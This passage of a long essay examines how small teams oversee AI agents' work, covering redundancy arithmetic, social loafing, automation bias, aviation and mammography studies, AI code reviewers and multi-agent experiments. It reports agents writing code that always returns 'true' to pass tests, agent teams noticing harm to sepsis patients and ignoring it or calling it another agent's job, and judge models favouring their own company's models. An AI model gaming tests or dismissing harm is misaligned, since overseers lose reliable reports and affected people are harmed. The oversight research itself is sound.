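Breaks address fatigue more directly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and moving people between tasks. Anthropic's testers had a lower refusal rate after 50 requests, which gives some reason to try both, but Anthropic did not test whether rest raises it again.

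Mitchell and colleagues also suggest pauses that require thought, such as asking people to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The person who asked the agent to delete the inactive accounts could first write down roughly how many there should be. If they wrote 40 and the command would delete 400, they would have a reason to open the list however alert they felt. Answering the question takes a few seconds, but it targets one particular mistake, so someone has to choose a different question for each kind of risky action. People may also resent these pauses. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

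## What is lost when a second person no longer checks

If one person approves the deletion of the wrong customer accounts, a colleague who also reviews the request may still stop it. The colleague adds less protection if the two tend to miss the same errors.

Two checks are independent if the chance that one misses an error does not depend on whether the other missed it. Breast cancer screening programmes try to make their checks independent. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and a conference may then decide the difficult cases.

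Two people can check the same work without checking it independently. If they run the same tests on a change, they will both miss any defect the tests don't cover. If they both read only the agent's summary, they will both believe a false statement in it. In either case, the second check adds little protection.

A sign-off is different again, because it records only that someone accepted the work.

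An independent check isn't necessarily a good one. Someone who skims a change in one minute without knowing what a colleague thought of it is checking independently, but probably poorly.

### Checks that nobody planned

Larger teams also catch errors without trying to. Explaining a task to the person taking it over can expose a gap. Newcomers ask why something works the way it does, and sometimes nobody has a good answer. Colleagues who depend on the work notice when it fails. If the invented team still had twelve people, whoever sends renewal notices to annual customers would soon notice that those customers were missing.

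In a cockpit, pilots make similar checks on each other automatically because they sit side by side, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. A pilot can notice that a colleague is sweating, closing their eyes or entering commands that make no sense. In a 1971 simulation cited in the study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to realise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. A cabin attendant who looked in every 15 minutes could take far longer.

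A team of three with many agents can lose all of these checks. When one person does a whole task alone, the team saves the time a handover would take but loses the check it provided. If the team stops hiring, it has no newcomers to ask questions. The next user of a piece of work may be another agent, which might work around a fault without telling anyone.

It is hard to know how many errors such checks catch, because people rarely record a casual question that led someone to fix a mistake. The checks also catch errors at different stages. A handover can expose an error before release, but a colleague who depends on the work often finds it only after it has done some damage.

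### The arithmetic of a second check

Engineers add backup parts because two independent parts rarely fail together. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with two independent brake circuits. If each fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred.

The same rule applies to people. If each checker misses a share *m* of errors, two independent checkers both miss *m*². If their misses are correlated, with a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

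*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

When *r* is 0, the checks are independent. When *r* is 1, both people miss exactly the same errors, and the second adds nothing.

Suppose the invented team somehow found time to read all 300 weekly changes, which contain six serious defects, and each reader missed 40% of them:

| Readers of each change | Share of defects missed | Defects missed per week |
|---|---|---|
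| One | 40% | 2.4 |
| Two, independent | 16% | 0.96 |
| Two, *r* = 0.5 | 28% | 1.68 |
| Two, *r* = 1 | 40% | 2.4 |

A second reader catches 60% of the defects that the first one missed if the two readers' misses are independent, but only 30% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they never talk to each other, because some defects are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easy defects and 70% of the hard ones, and half of the defects are hard. Each reviewer then misses 40% overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 16% of the defects, but in this example both miss 25%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38. Keeping reviewers apart therefore isn't enough to make their misses independent. It also helps if different defects are hard for each of them, for instance because one reads the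 code while the other tries out the feature as a customer would.

A second reading also takes time that the team could use to read a change nobody has read. The team's 24 weekly review hours allow 96 readings. If it reads 96 different changes once, it catches an average of 1.15 defects. If two people independently read each of 48 changes, it catches an average of 0.81. A team that can't read everything therefore catches more defects by reading more changes once than by reading fewer changes twice, unless it can tell which changes are most likely to contain defects.

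### Pairs that did no better than individuals

Experiments with automated systems suggest that the members of real pairs can be far from independent of each other. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 48 students working alone and 48 pairs flew a simulated aircraft (published in a journal as *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka et al., 2000). An automated aid announced events and told the students how to respond. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always accurate.

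On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If both members of a pair had monitored independently, each missing events at that average rate, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events.

The study's design probably made the second person less useful than a colleague could be. Only the first student could press the buttons, and the second also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. The second student was more like a colleague who glances at a change between other tasks than one who sits down to read it. A companion study with professional pilots found that automation bias persisted in crews, but it didn't compare them with pilots working alone.

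Skitka also tested ways to reduce these errors. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who learned about the typical errors people make with automation followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Knowing about automation bias may help people question a system's instructions, but it doesn't show them where to look for problems the system fails to report.

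### Social loafing

One reason pairs find fewer failures than expected is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than when working alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner who monitored the same system. Partners who expected the experimenter to judge only the team's performance cross-checked the system less often and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

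The formula shows how this can happen. If readers on the invented team become 25% less effective because they share the work, each catches 45% of the defects instead of 60%. Two such readers with a correlation of 0.5 would miss 2.56 of the six weekly defects, slightly more than the 2.4 that one careful reader would miss.

Loafing disappeared in Cymek's experiments when people expected feedback on their own performance. Each partner then monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pair found more failures than one person did. Adding a second name to the approval form would not provide this feedback, but a team could do so by recording how many planted errors each reader catches.

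Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, note that people loaf more when nobody can identify their contribution, when it overlaps with someone else's, and when their co-worker performs well. In one earlier experiment, two people inspected chemical products one after the other. When the first inspector made almost no mistakes, the second gradually checked less often and missed more defects than people who inspected alone.

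The second reviewer's effort can also depend on the quality of the first check. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites studies that found no loafing when a partner was moderately reliable, and others in which people worked harder to make up for a weak one. A team that puts its best reviewer first may get less from the second. Hiding the first reviewer's comments until the second has finished would at least prevent the second from relying on them.

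### Looking without seeing

Cymek and colleagues tested whether people also loaf when their partner is a machine. They asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but then the robot missed five defects.

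Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, compared with 4.23 for students who worked alone. Yet both groups spent about the same time searching and examined almost the whole of each board. The researchers could track this because students had to move a small window across a blurred image to see each part of the board. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot looked at the defects without paying enough attention to recognise them.

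The sample was small, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller. The researchers also acknowledge that the students may have become less suspicious after the robot's long run of correct results, which would be complacency rather than loafing.

Either way, the result is a problem for teams that judge reviews by how long they take. Records of reading time and files opened would have looked equally good for both groups. The result also weakens the idea that people in small teams can't hide a lack of effort, since colleagues can see when someone skips a review but not when someone is distracted during it.

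### Can an extra checker make things worse?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could backfire for three reasons: a shared cause can defeat all the safeguards at once, people may do less because they expect others to do the work, and an organisation may take more risks because it feels protected.

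Sagan illustrated the first reason with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if another stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. Suppose, unrealistically, that each engine fails on 1% of flights and that an aircraft can fly on any one engine. An aircraft with one engine would then crash on 1% of flights. Adding a second engine would lower the rate to about 0.8%, but adding a third would raise it to about 1.2%.

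An extra reviewer rarely does damage, but can introduce an error by asking for a bad correction. More often, both reviewers fail for the same reason, such as a misleading description of a change's purpose.

Sagan's third reason is probably the most relevant to teams that use agents, because these teams can raise output so easily. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, he uses it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the company that made the shuttle's rockets first supported postponing the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds after an official reminded them that a critical joint had a backup seal. The cold made both seals less resilient, and both failed. Other writers blame pressure to launch on time, or rules that had gradually come to treat the risk as normal. By Sagan's reasoning, the invented team could end up less safe than before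 if it adds a second reader and then lets its agents make riskier changes.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's argument about shirking depends on numbers that nobody had measured. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. A force of six would then be useless, which Bunn found implausible because many sites employ far more guards. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, a larger force performs much better and its effectiveness never falls to zero.

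A team of three usually chooses between one checker and two, and the disagreement matters less for that choice. Even under Sagan's assumption, two guards are 84% effective together, compared with 75% for one and 83% for three. The case against a tenth reviewer is therefore much stronger than the case against a second, provided that the second doesn't just repeat the first one's mistakes.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that the mechanisms are coherent, but not how strong they are in a particular team.

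### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly while the other sleeps during the cruise phase of long flights. Rutten and colleagues assessed the idea for EASA using interviews, a large survey of pilots and two sets of simulator experiments. They concluded that safety equal to that of two pilots on duty "can currently not be demonstrated".

Cross-checking was one of the main obstacles to flying with one pilot. A computer can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace a second pilot's check on every decision. In one simulated flight, a pilot who was alone during a medical emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion. When the second pilot returned, they worked through the decision together and corrected it. One case can't show how often a second pilot prevents such an error.

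Bringing the second person back was also hard. Studies suggest that people can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. After an interrupted rest period, crews reported difficulty working as a team again, partly because one member had missed so much. A colleague who is available only in an emergency is therefore a weaker safeguard than one who has been following the work. The same may be true of a programmer called in to judge an unfamiliar change.

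In a more favourable result, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a rest period short, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The researchers couldn't judge how well the manufacturers' planned systems would work because the manufacturers hadn't shared details of them. Their conclusion means that nobody has shown the arrangement to be safe enough, which doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

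EASA now plans to develop new cockpit technology on flights that still have two pilots on duty, and to use the results before it considers reducing the crew. A software team could similarly keep the second reader while it tries out a replacement, and record what only the second reader catches. If it removes the reader first, it will have much less to compare the replacement with.

In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration ended an exemption that let pilots fly certain Cessna Citation jets alone, because of safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The exemption had lasted 40 years, and its end affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The decision suggests that a rule allowing people to work alone can fail because they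 ignore its conditions, even if the conditions are sound, but it doesn't measure how many errors a second pilot catches.

### One radiologist for most mammograms

A Swedish breast screening trial called MASAI had much better results when it removed the second reader from most cases. European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that many countries have too few specialists to sustain this. MASAI randomly assigned about 100,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI.

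In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also gave the radiologists information to help them interpret the images.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's review, covers a trial that compared screening with and without AI. With AI, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that only about one examination in eight had a second reader. Yet screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and false alarms did not rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the rates were 6.1 and 5.1 and the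 difference just missed statistical significance.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Radiologists overlooked some of these tumours, and others grew quickly after the examination. Results published in 2026 showed 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was acceptably close to standard reading or better, and it was. Screening with AI also detected a significantly larger share of the cancers present, while specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

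The radiologists in MASAI could see the software's assessment, so the two checks weren't independent. Some radiologists may have relied on the software too much, but the comparison of outcomes already includes any such effect. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the checks separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result, and a conference reviewed any case with a high enough AI score even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement performed better than ordinary double reading, but it added the AI's check without removing either radiologist's.

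### Why screening could spare a reader

The two attempts to remove a person differ partly in what researchers could measure. Interval cancers show some of what screening missed, and MASAI included enough women to compare how many occurred in each group. Airline accidents are so rare that no trial of a reasonable size could compare accident rates with one pilot and two, so Rutten and colleagues had to reason scenario by scenario. In many scenarios, they could not rule out a loss of safety.

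The radiologists' task is also much narrower than a pilot's. They look for signs of one disease in standard images, and researchers had measured the error rates of both people and software before the trial. A pilot may have to deal with a fire, a storm or a sick passenger, and has to identify the problem before choosing what to do. Testing whether a machine can replace a colleague is far harder when nobody can list everything the colleague might notice.

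Software teams fall between the two. The invented team's agents produce about 300 serious defects a year, roughly as many as the cancers that screening found in each half of MASAI. That would be enough to compare two ways of reviewing if the team could find the defects. But software has no routine equivalent of the follow-up that reveals interval cancers. Some defects cause an obvious failure, while others corrupt data unnoticed for years. Changes also vary much more than mammograms do, so a review method that works for web pages may fail for payments.

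MASAI also kept a second reader for the examinations with the highest scores. For the invented team, reading flagged changes twice can catch more defects than following the earlier advice to read more changes once. As before, its agents flag 60 changes containing four of the six defects. After reading each of these once, the team has 36 of its 96 readings left. If it uses them on unflagged changes, it catches 2.58 defects in total, on average. If it uses them for an independent second reading of flagged changes, it catches 2.98.

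But flags can be least reliable for the errors that people also miss. In Norwegian data, the version of the software that MASAI used gave its top score to 87% of cancers found by screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Under MASAI's rule, only one reader would have examined the mammograms for the other 55%.

The advantage also depends on whether the second reader tends to miss the same defects as the first. If the two readers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the team catches 2.69 defects, barely more than the 2.58 it would catch by reading unflagged changes instead. The second reader would therefore do best to start from the original request and judge the change before seeing the first reader's comments.

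## AI agents that check other agents

In a small team, a second person has little time to review changes, but a second AI agent can review every one, including all 300 that the hypothetical team makes each week. This adds to the team's oversight capacity only if the reviewing agent finds serious errors that other checks miss and someone then corrects them. It adds almost no protection if the reviewing agent misunderstands the task in the same way as the agent that did the work, or if people ignore its warnings.

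### What each kind of check can catch

Fixed tests cover only the cases somebody chose, and formal verification, as in the Fermat proof, needs an exact statement of what people want. A language model that reviews finished work can catch problems nobody wrote a test for. For example, it might flag that customers who pay once a year aren't inactive, but it might also miss this or flag something harmless.

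An agent can monitor another agent's actions instead of checking its product. Suppose an agent fixes a bug correctly but also copies customer data to an outside service. The code could pass every test and review, and only a check on the agent's actions would expose the copying. However, a monitor that looks for forbidden actions would probably have found nothing wrong with the fruit-fly analysis, so neither kind of check can replace the other. Even for conduct alone, Martin and colleagues combined several safeguards because they considered no single one sufficient to contain a team of agents.

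### The case for automated review

The argument that unchecked work must grow assumes that checking grows only with the number of people. That assumption fails with AI reviewers, because a team that buys computing power to write more code can also buy more to review it. The reviewers don't tire after 50 changes, and they can leave disputed cases to people. Osmani has agents sort incoming changes by risk, spends a few minutes confirming the ones rated safe, and reads the dangerous ones carefully.

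Osmani reports that an AI reviewer at Anthropic raised the share of pull requests that received a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. These figures do not measure how many defects the reviewer misses.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, directly measured how often AI agents miss bugs when checking code. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each one to the change that introduced it. They then gave agents the code as it stood at the time of that change, without mentioning a bug, and counted the bug as found if it was among the agent's five most serious findings. On 1,000 changes from open-source projects, the best agent found 71.9% of the bugs, while a model from five months earlier found 47.7%.

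The best agent also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the change was in the shared code. At that rate, it would find an average of 3.9 of the invented team's six weekly defects, compared with 1.15 for three people who read 96 changes.

Five findings on each of 300 changes make 1,500 findings a week. If a person takes one minute to judge each, the work takes 25 hours, and the team has 24. The team could instead let the agent that wrote the code act on the findings, but then no person would judge whether they were right.

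### Teams that stopped reading code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a group at OpenAI that spent five months building a software product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed agents that produced about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and agents did almost all of the reviewing. The agent that wrote a change checked it, asked other agents to review it, and revised it until they approved it.

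The engineers put their effort into other checks. They wrote automated rules about how parts of the program could depend on each other, and enabled agents to start the application, operate it and read its logs. People still set priorities, turned users' feedback into requirements and judged the results. At first they also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. When that became too much, they wrote down their standards and had agents do the cleanup.

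The group merged an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, or about 52 a week for three people. Three people could manage the 13 hours needed to read each for 15 minutes, but a careful reading would probably have taken much longer, because a pull request contributed an average of about 670 lines to the finished product. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce work this fast, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is reasonable for an internal trial version, but much less so for a payment system, where money may be lost before an error is corrected.

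The software company StrongDM went further and banned human code review. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains that ordinary tests were inadequate because agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true". The three-person team replaced these tests with scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. The team often kept the scenarios outside the codebase so that agents couldn't tailor the code to them. A language model then judged what share of the attempts would satisfy the user.

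StrongDM's agents also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive, which let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour. If an agent misunderstood the real service, the imitation and the product could contain the same mistake. According to *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), the team tried to reduce this risk by checking its imitations against widely used software written for the real services. Willison was surprised that a team would use this approach for security software that managed users' permissions.

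Neither company published how many defects reached users or how many its automated reviewers missed, and neither compared its methods with human review of similar work. Their accounts show that small teams can ship working software without routinely reading the code, but outsiders can't tell how safe it is. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

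Other developers are moving in the same direction without adopting a rule. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use. For people who ran fleets of agents, the share was below 30%. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for code written with AI, and to 46% for other code.

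### Missed bugs and false alarms

The 71.9% in Yang and colleagues' study is close to the top of the published range. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that the strongest review agent it tested found only about a third of known defects. The two benchmarks use different bugs and agents, so neither figure predicts what a reviewer will find in a particular team's code. Yang and colleagues also tested agents on 800 changes from a large company's private code, and performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Confirming those bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. Agents also did worse on large changes that mixed several kinds of edit, and they sometimes relied on a misleading description of the change.

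A reviewer can find more bugs by commenting on everything, so a team also needs to know how many of the comments are useful. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), the tool of the same name found 12–20% of the known issues, and 25–38% of its comments matched one. Some versions of Claude Code found 23–29% of the issues, but only 7–8% of their comments matched one, so a person would read about 13 comments for each match. These figures probably overstate the rate of false alarms, because lists of known issues are rarely complete and a valid comment about an unlisted issue counts as a false alarm.

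*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) classed 37,512 of 53,086 AI review comments in popular Python projects, or 71%, as useful. Most of these counted as useful because someone had marked the discussion as resolved, which people can do without changing the code. When developers explained why they had left a comment unresolved, the most common reasons included a wrong suggestion and a deliberate design choice. Comments that included a ready-made edit were the most likely to be resolved, perhaps because the edits were good or because accepting one takes a single click.

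Acting on more review comments doesn't necessarily mean catching more serious errors. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor issues, but they didn't find more of the serious ones or save any time. The reviews drew their attention to the places the AI had commented on. Such reviews are little help to a team whose main problem is a few serious defects among hundreds of changes.

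AI reviewers seem especially weak at checking the standing instructions that teams write for their agents. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), OpenCode raised only 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised about such files, and Claude raised only 3.2%. In one case, OpenCode praised guidance that a person had objected to because it described a folder that didn't exist. A mistake in these instructions can affect every later change, so having people read them is a good use of their time.

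### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A reviewer model from a different company may not provide an independent check, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

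Models from the same company shared more errors. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the two best models on the market may therefore give a team less independence than it expects.

These percentages apply only to cases where both models are wrong and don't measure how often that happens, so they aren't miss rates. Suppose a reviewer works out its own answer and objects whenever the other model's answer differs. If both are wrong but disagree, as they did 40% of the time in the set of 71 models, the reviewer objects and a person can investigate. The danger is that both give the same wrong answer, because the reviewer then accepts it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models in this way, especially models from the judge's own company.

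More recent results from law are worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting stronger ones may explain part of that gap. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A team that sent every disagreement to a person would therefore miss unanimous wrong answers on at most 1.6% of the questions, though that person might have many disagreements to settle.

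In a comparison that Osmani cites, an engineer ran four AI code review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the places where at least one tool found a problem, 93.4% were flagged by only one. This seems to point the other way, but the tools may have disagreed partly because many of their findings were false alarms, and the comparison leaves out any defects that all four missed.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) avoids this problem by using security flaws that were already known. Across 265 flawed code changes, eight AI reviewers each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. The best reviewer missed about 58, and all eight missed 23, so the other seven found about 35 of the flaws that the best one missed. Extra reviewers therefore helped considerably, but much less than they would have if their misses had been independent. Four of the reviewers performed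 about equally well, and if each had missed a quarter of the flaws independently, the four together would have missed only about one.

An AI reviewer may complement a person better than it does another AI. In Yang and colleagues' data, the best agent missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those that people found only later. If people catch 60% of bugs, as the invented team's readers do, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.17 between human and AI misses, well below the 0.5 assumed earlier for two human readers. The true correlation may be higher, because Yang and colleagues couldn't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

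### When no agent takes responsibility

Groups of agents can also fail to act on errors that one of them would have caught alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

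In the agent team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the agent team's programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. The people overseeing a group of agents therefore can't infer how it will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a group on a different task.

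Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, peer review among the coders and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped two of the models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

The researchers then used a model to search the agents' records for three actions: running the complete program on real data, noticing that it would harm patients, and trying to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. When agents in teams did notice harm, they were more likely than single agents to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. The three actions statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

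This resembles the social loafing in Cymek's experiments, but the agents probably weren't saving effort. Each agent kept to its assigned part of the program, as people usually want, and nobody had assigned any of them the whole program.

Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, often helped. Combining this with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work was the most reliable remedy. The specification helped only modestly by itself, perhaps because it made agents more cautious but did not make them test the complete program more often. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and its "safer" programs cost more to use because safety conflicted with low cost. But a small team can cheaply make one agent responsible for checking how all the pieces work together.

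Agents can also agree too readily. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A reviewing agent that has spotted a problem could give way to a false consensus in the same way. Having each agent review the work separately before discussing it, as with human readers, would at least preserve the objection.

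These agents all had the same goal, but in a team of three people, each person's agents may have different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served several users with separate agents for each user. Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings tested. In one, four users each wanted a software fix merged before a deadline, but there wasn't enough testing capacity for all the fixes. With Opus 5, separate agents merged fixes worth 81% of the achievable value, while a single shared agent reached 92%. When the researchers told every agent which fixes mattered most, and a lead agent announced which one to drop, the separate agents reached 97%.

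In another setting, agents shared a computing budget, and many did nothing as the group grew. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. Adding a lead agent improved the results at every size. These experiments measured coordination rather than error-catching, but they suggest that the invented team's three members should agree on priorities themselves instead of leaving that to their agents.

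### Who checks the checker?

If one agent reviews another's work, someone has to judge whether the reviewer is any good. A third agent could do it, but then someone has to judge the third, and so on. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes a version of this objection to StrongDM's method, in which no person reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the imitation services. This chain of reviewers ends when a team compares a checker's verdicts with something the checker did not produce, such as a known bug or a failure in use.

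A small team can use its own past bugs to test an AI reviewer, and Yang and colleagues recommend that developers build such a test. For each bug it has fixed, the team finds the earlier change that last touched the faulty lines. Someone has to confirm that this change caused the bug, because it may only have tidied the code. The team then restores the project to its state before the change was merged, removes all later history so that the reviewer can't find the fix, and asks for an ordinary review of the change.

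Suppose the invented team tests the reviewer on 50 old bugs and it finds 35. The estimated miss rate is 30%, but with so few bugs the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. Bugs that escaped earlier reviews make a better test than bugs a colleague caught at once, which the agents in Yang and colleagues' study found more easily. The team should also include some changes without bugs, because a reviewer that objects to every change would never miss a bug. The team needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the reviewer's instructions.

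A team can estimate its AI reviewer's miss rate by counting the missed defects that later cause failures. Over 12 weeks, the invented team's agents produce about 72 serious defects. Suppose the reviewer catches 48 and misses 24, and 12 of the missed defects have caused a visible failure so far. The team would then calculate a miss rate of 20% (12 of 60 known defects), when the true rate is 33% (24 of 72). The estimate rises toward the true rate as more missed defects surface, so the team should treat a recent estimate as a minimum.

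Neither method can count defects that never cause a failure anyone notices. To find them, a person has to read some of the changes the reviewer approved.

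## Whether overseers keep the skill to judge the work

A person who reads changes that an AI reviewer approved will find the hidden defects only if they can still recognise a defect. They need skill at the task (such as programming), knowledge of the particular system (how the team's payment code works, and why), and awareness of its current state (what the agents changed this morning).

People can lose any of these and keep the others. An expert programmer who joins the invented team has the skill but doesn't know the system. A founding member back from a month's holiday has the skill and knows the system, but doesn't know what the agents did during that month. Someone who watches the dashboard all day may know which agents are running but be unable to tell whether their code is right. Catching up on the present state may take hours, learning a system can take months, and learning to program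 well takes years.

### How automation removes practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how automation could cause all of these losses. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers were taking over processes that people had run by hand.

The argument starts with designers, who automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. But operators learned to control the plant by running it every day, and physical skills deteriorate without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner when taking over.

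Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. New operators can't learn it in a classroom alone, since they would understand and remember little without practice. Operators also need time to build up a sense of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

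The operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. The better the automation, the less often this happens and the less practice the operator gets. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. The first people to monitor a new system can rely on skills they learned doing the work manually, but their successors won't have those skills.

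Much of this applies to people who oversee agents, although they are often under less time pressure. A programmer can stop an agent, restore yesterday's version and spend a day working out what happened, whereas a pilot can't stop an aircraft in flight. For most software teams, losing track of what the system is doing at the moment is therefore less dangerous than losing the ability to understand the code.

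Bainbridge also asked how people could check a computer that had replaced them because it made better decisions. They could judge only whether its decisions seemed acceptable, and Bainbridge called checking it "an impossible task". That is too pessimistic for work that is easier to check than to do. A person can confirm that a program produces the right invoice without being able to write the program. The objection is much stronger for a design decision whose consequences appear years later.

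*Ironies of Automation* argues from examples and earlier studies, so it doesn't establish how much skill people lose or how quickly. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews case studies from three fields and finds the same problems, despite faster and more reliable technology.

### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues measured how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software after they had begun using it in other examinations.

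*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the software. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without it. The uncertainty range for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

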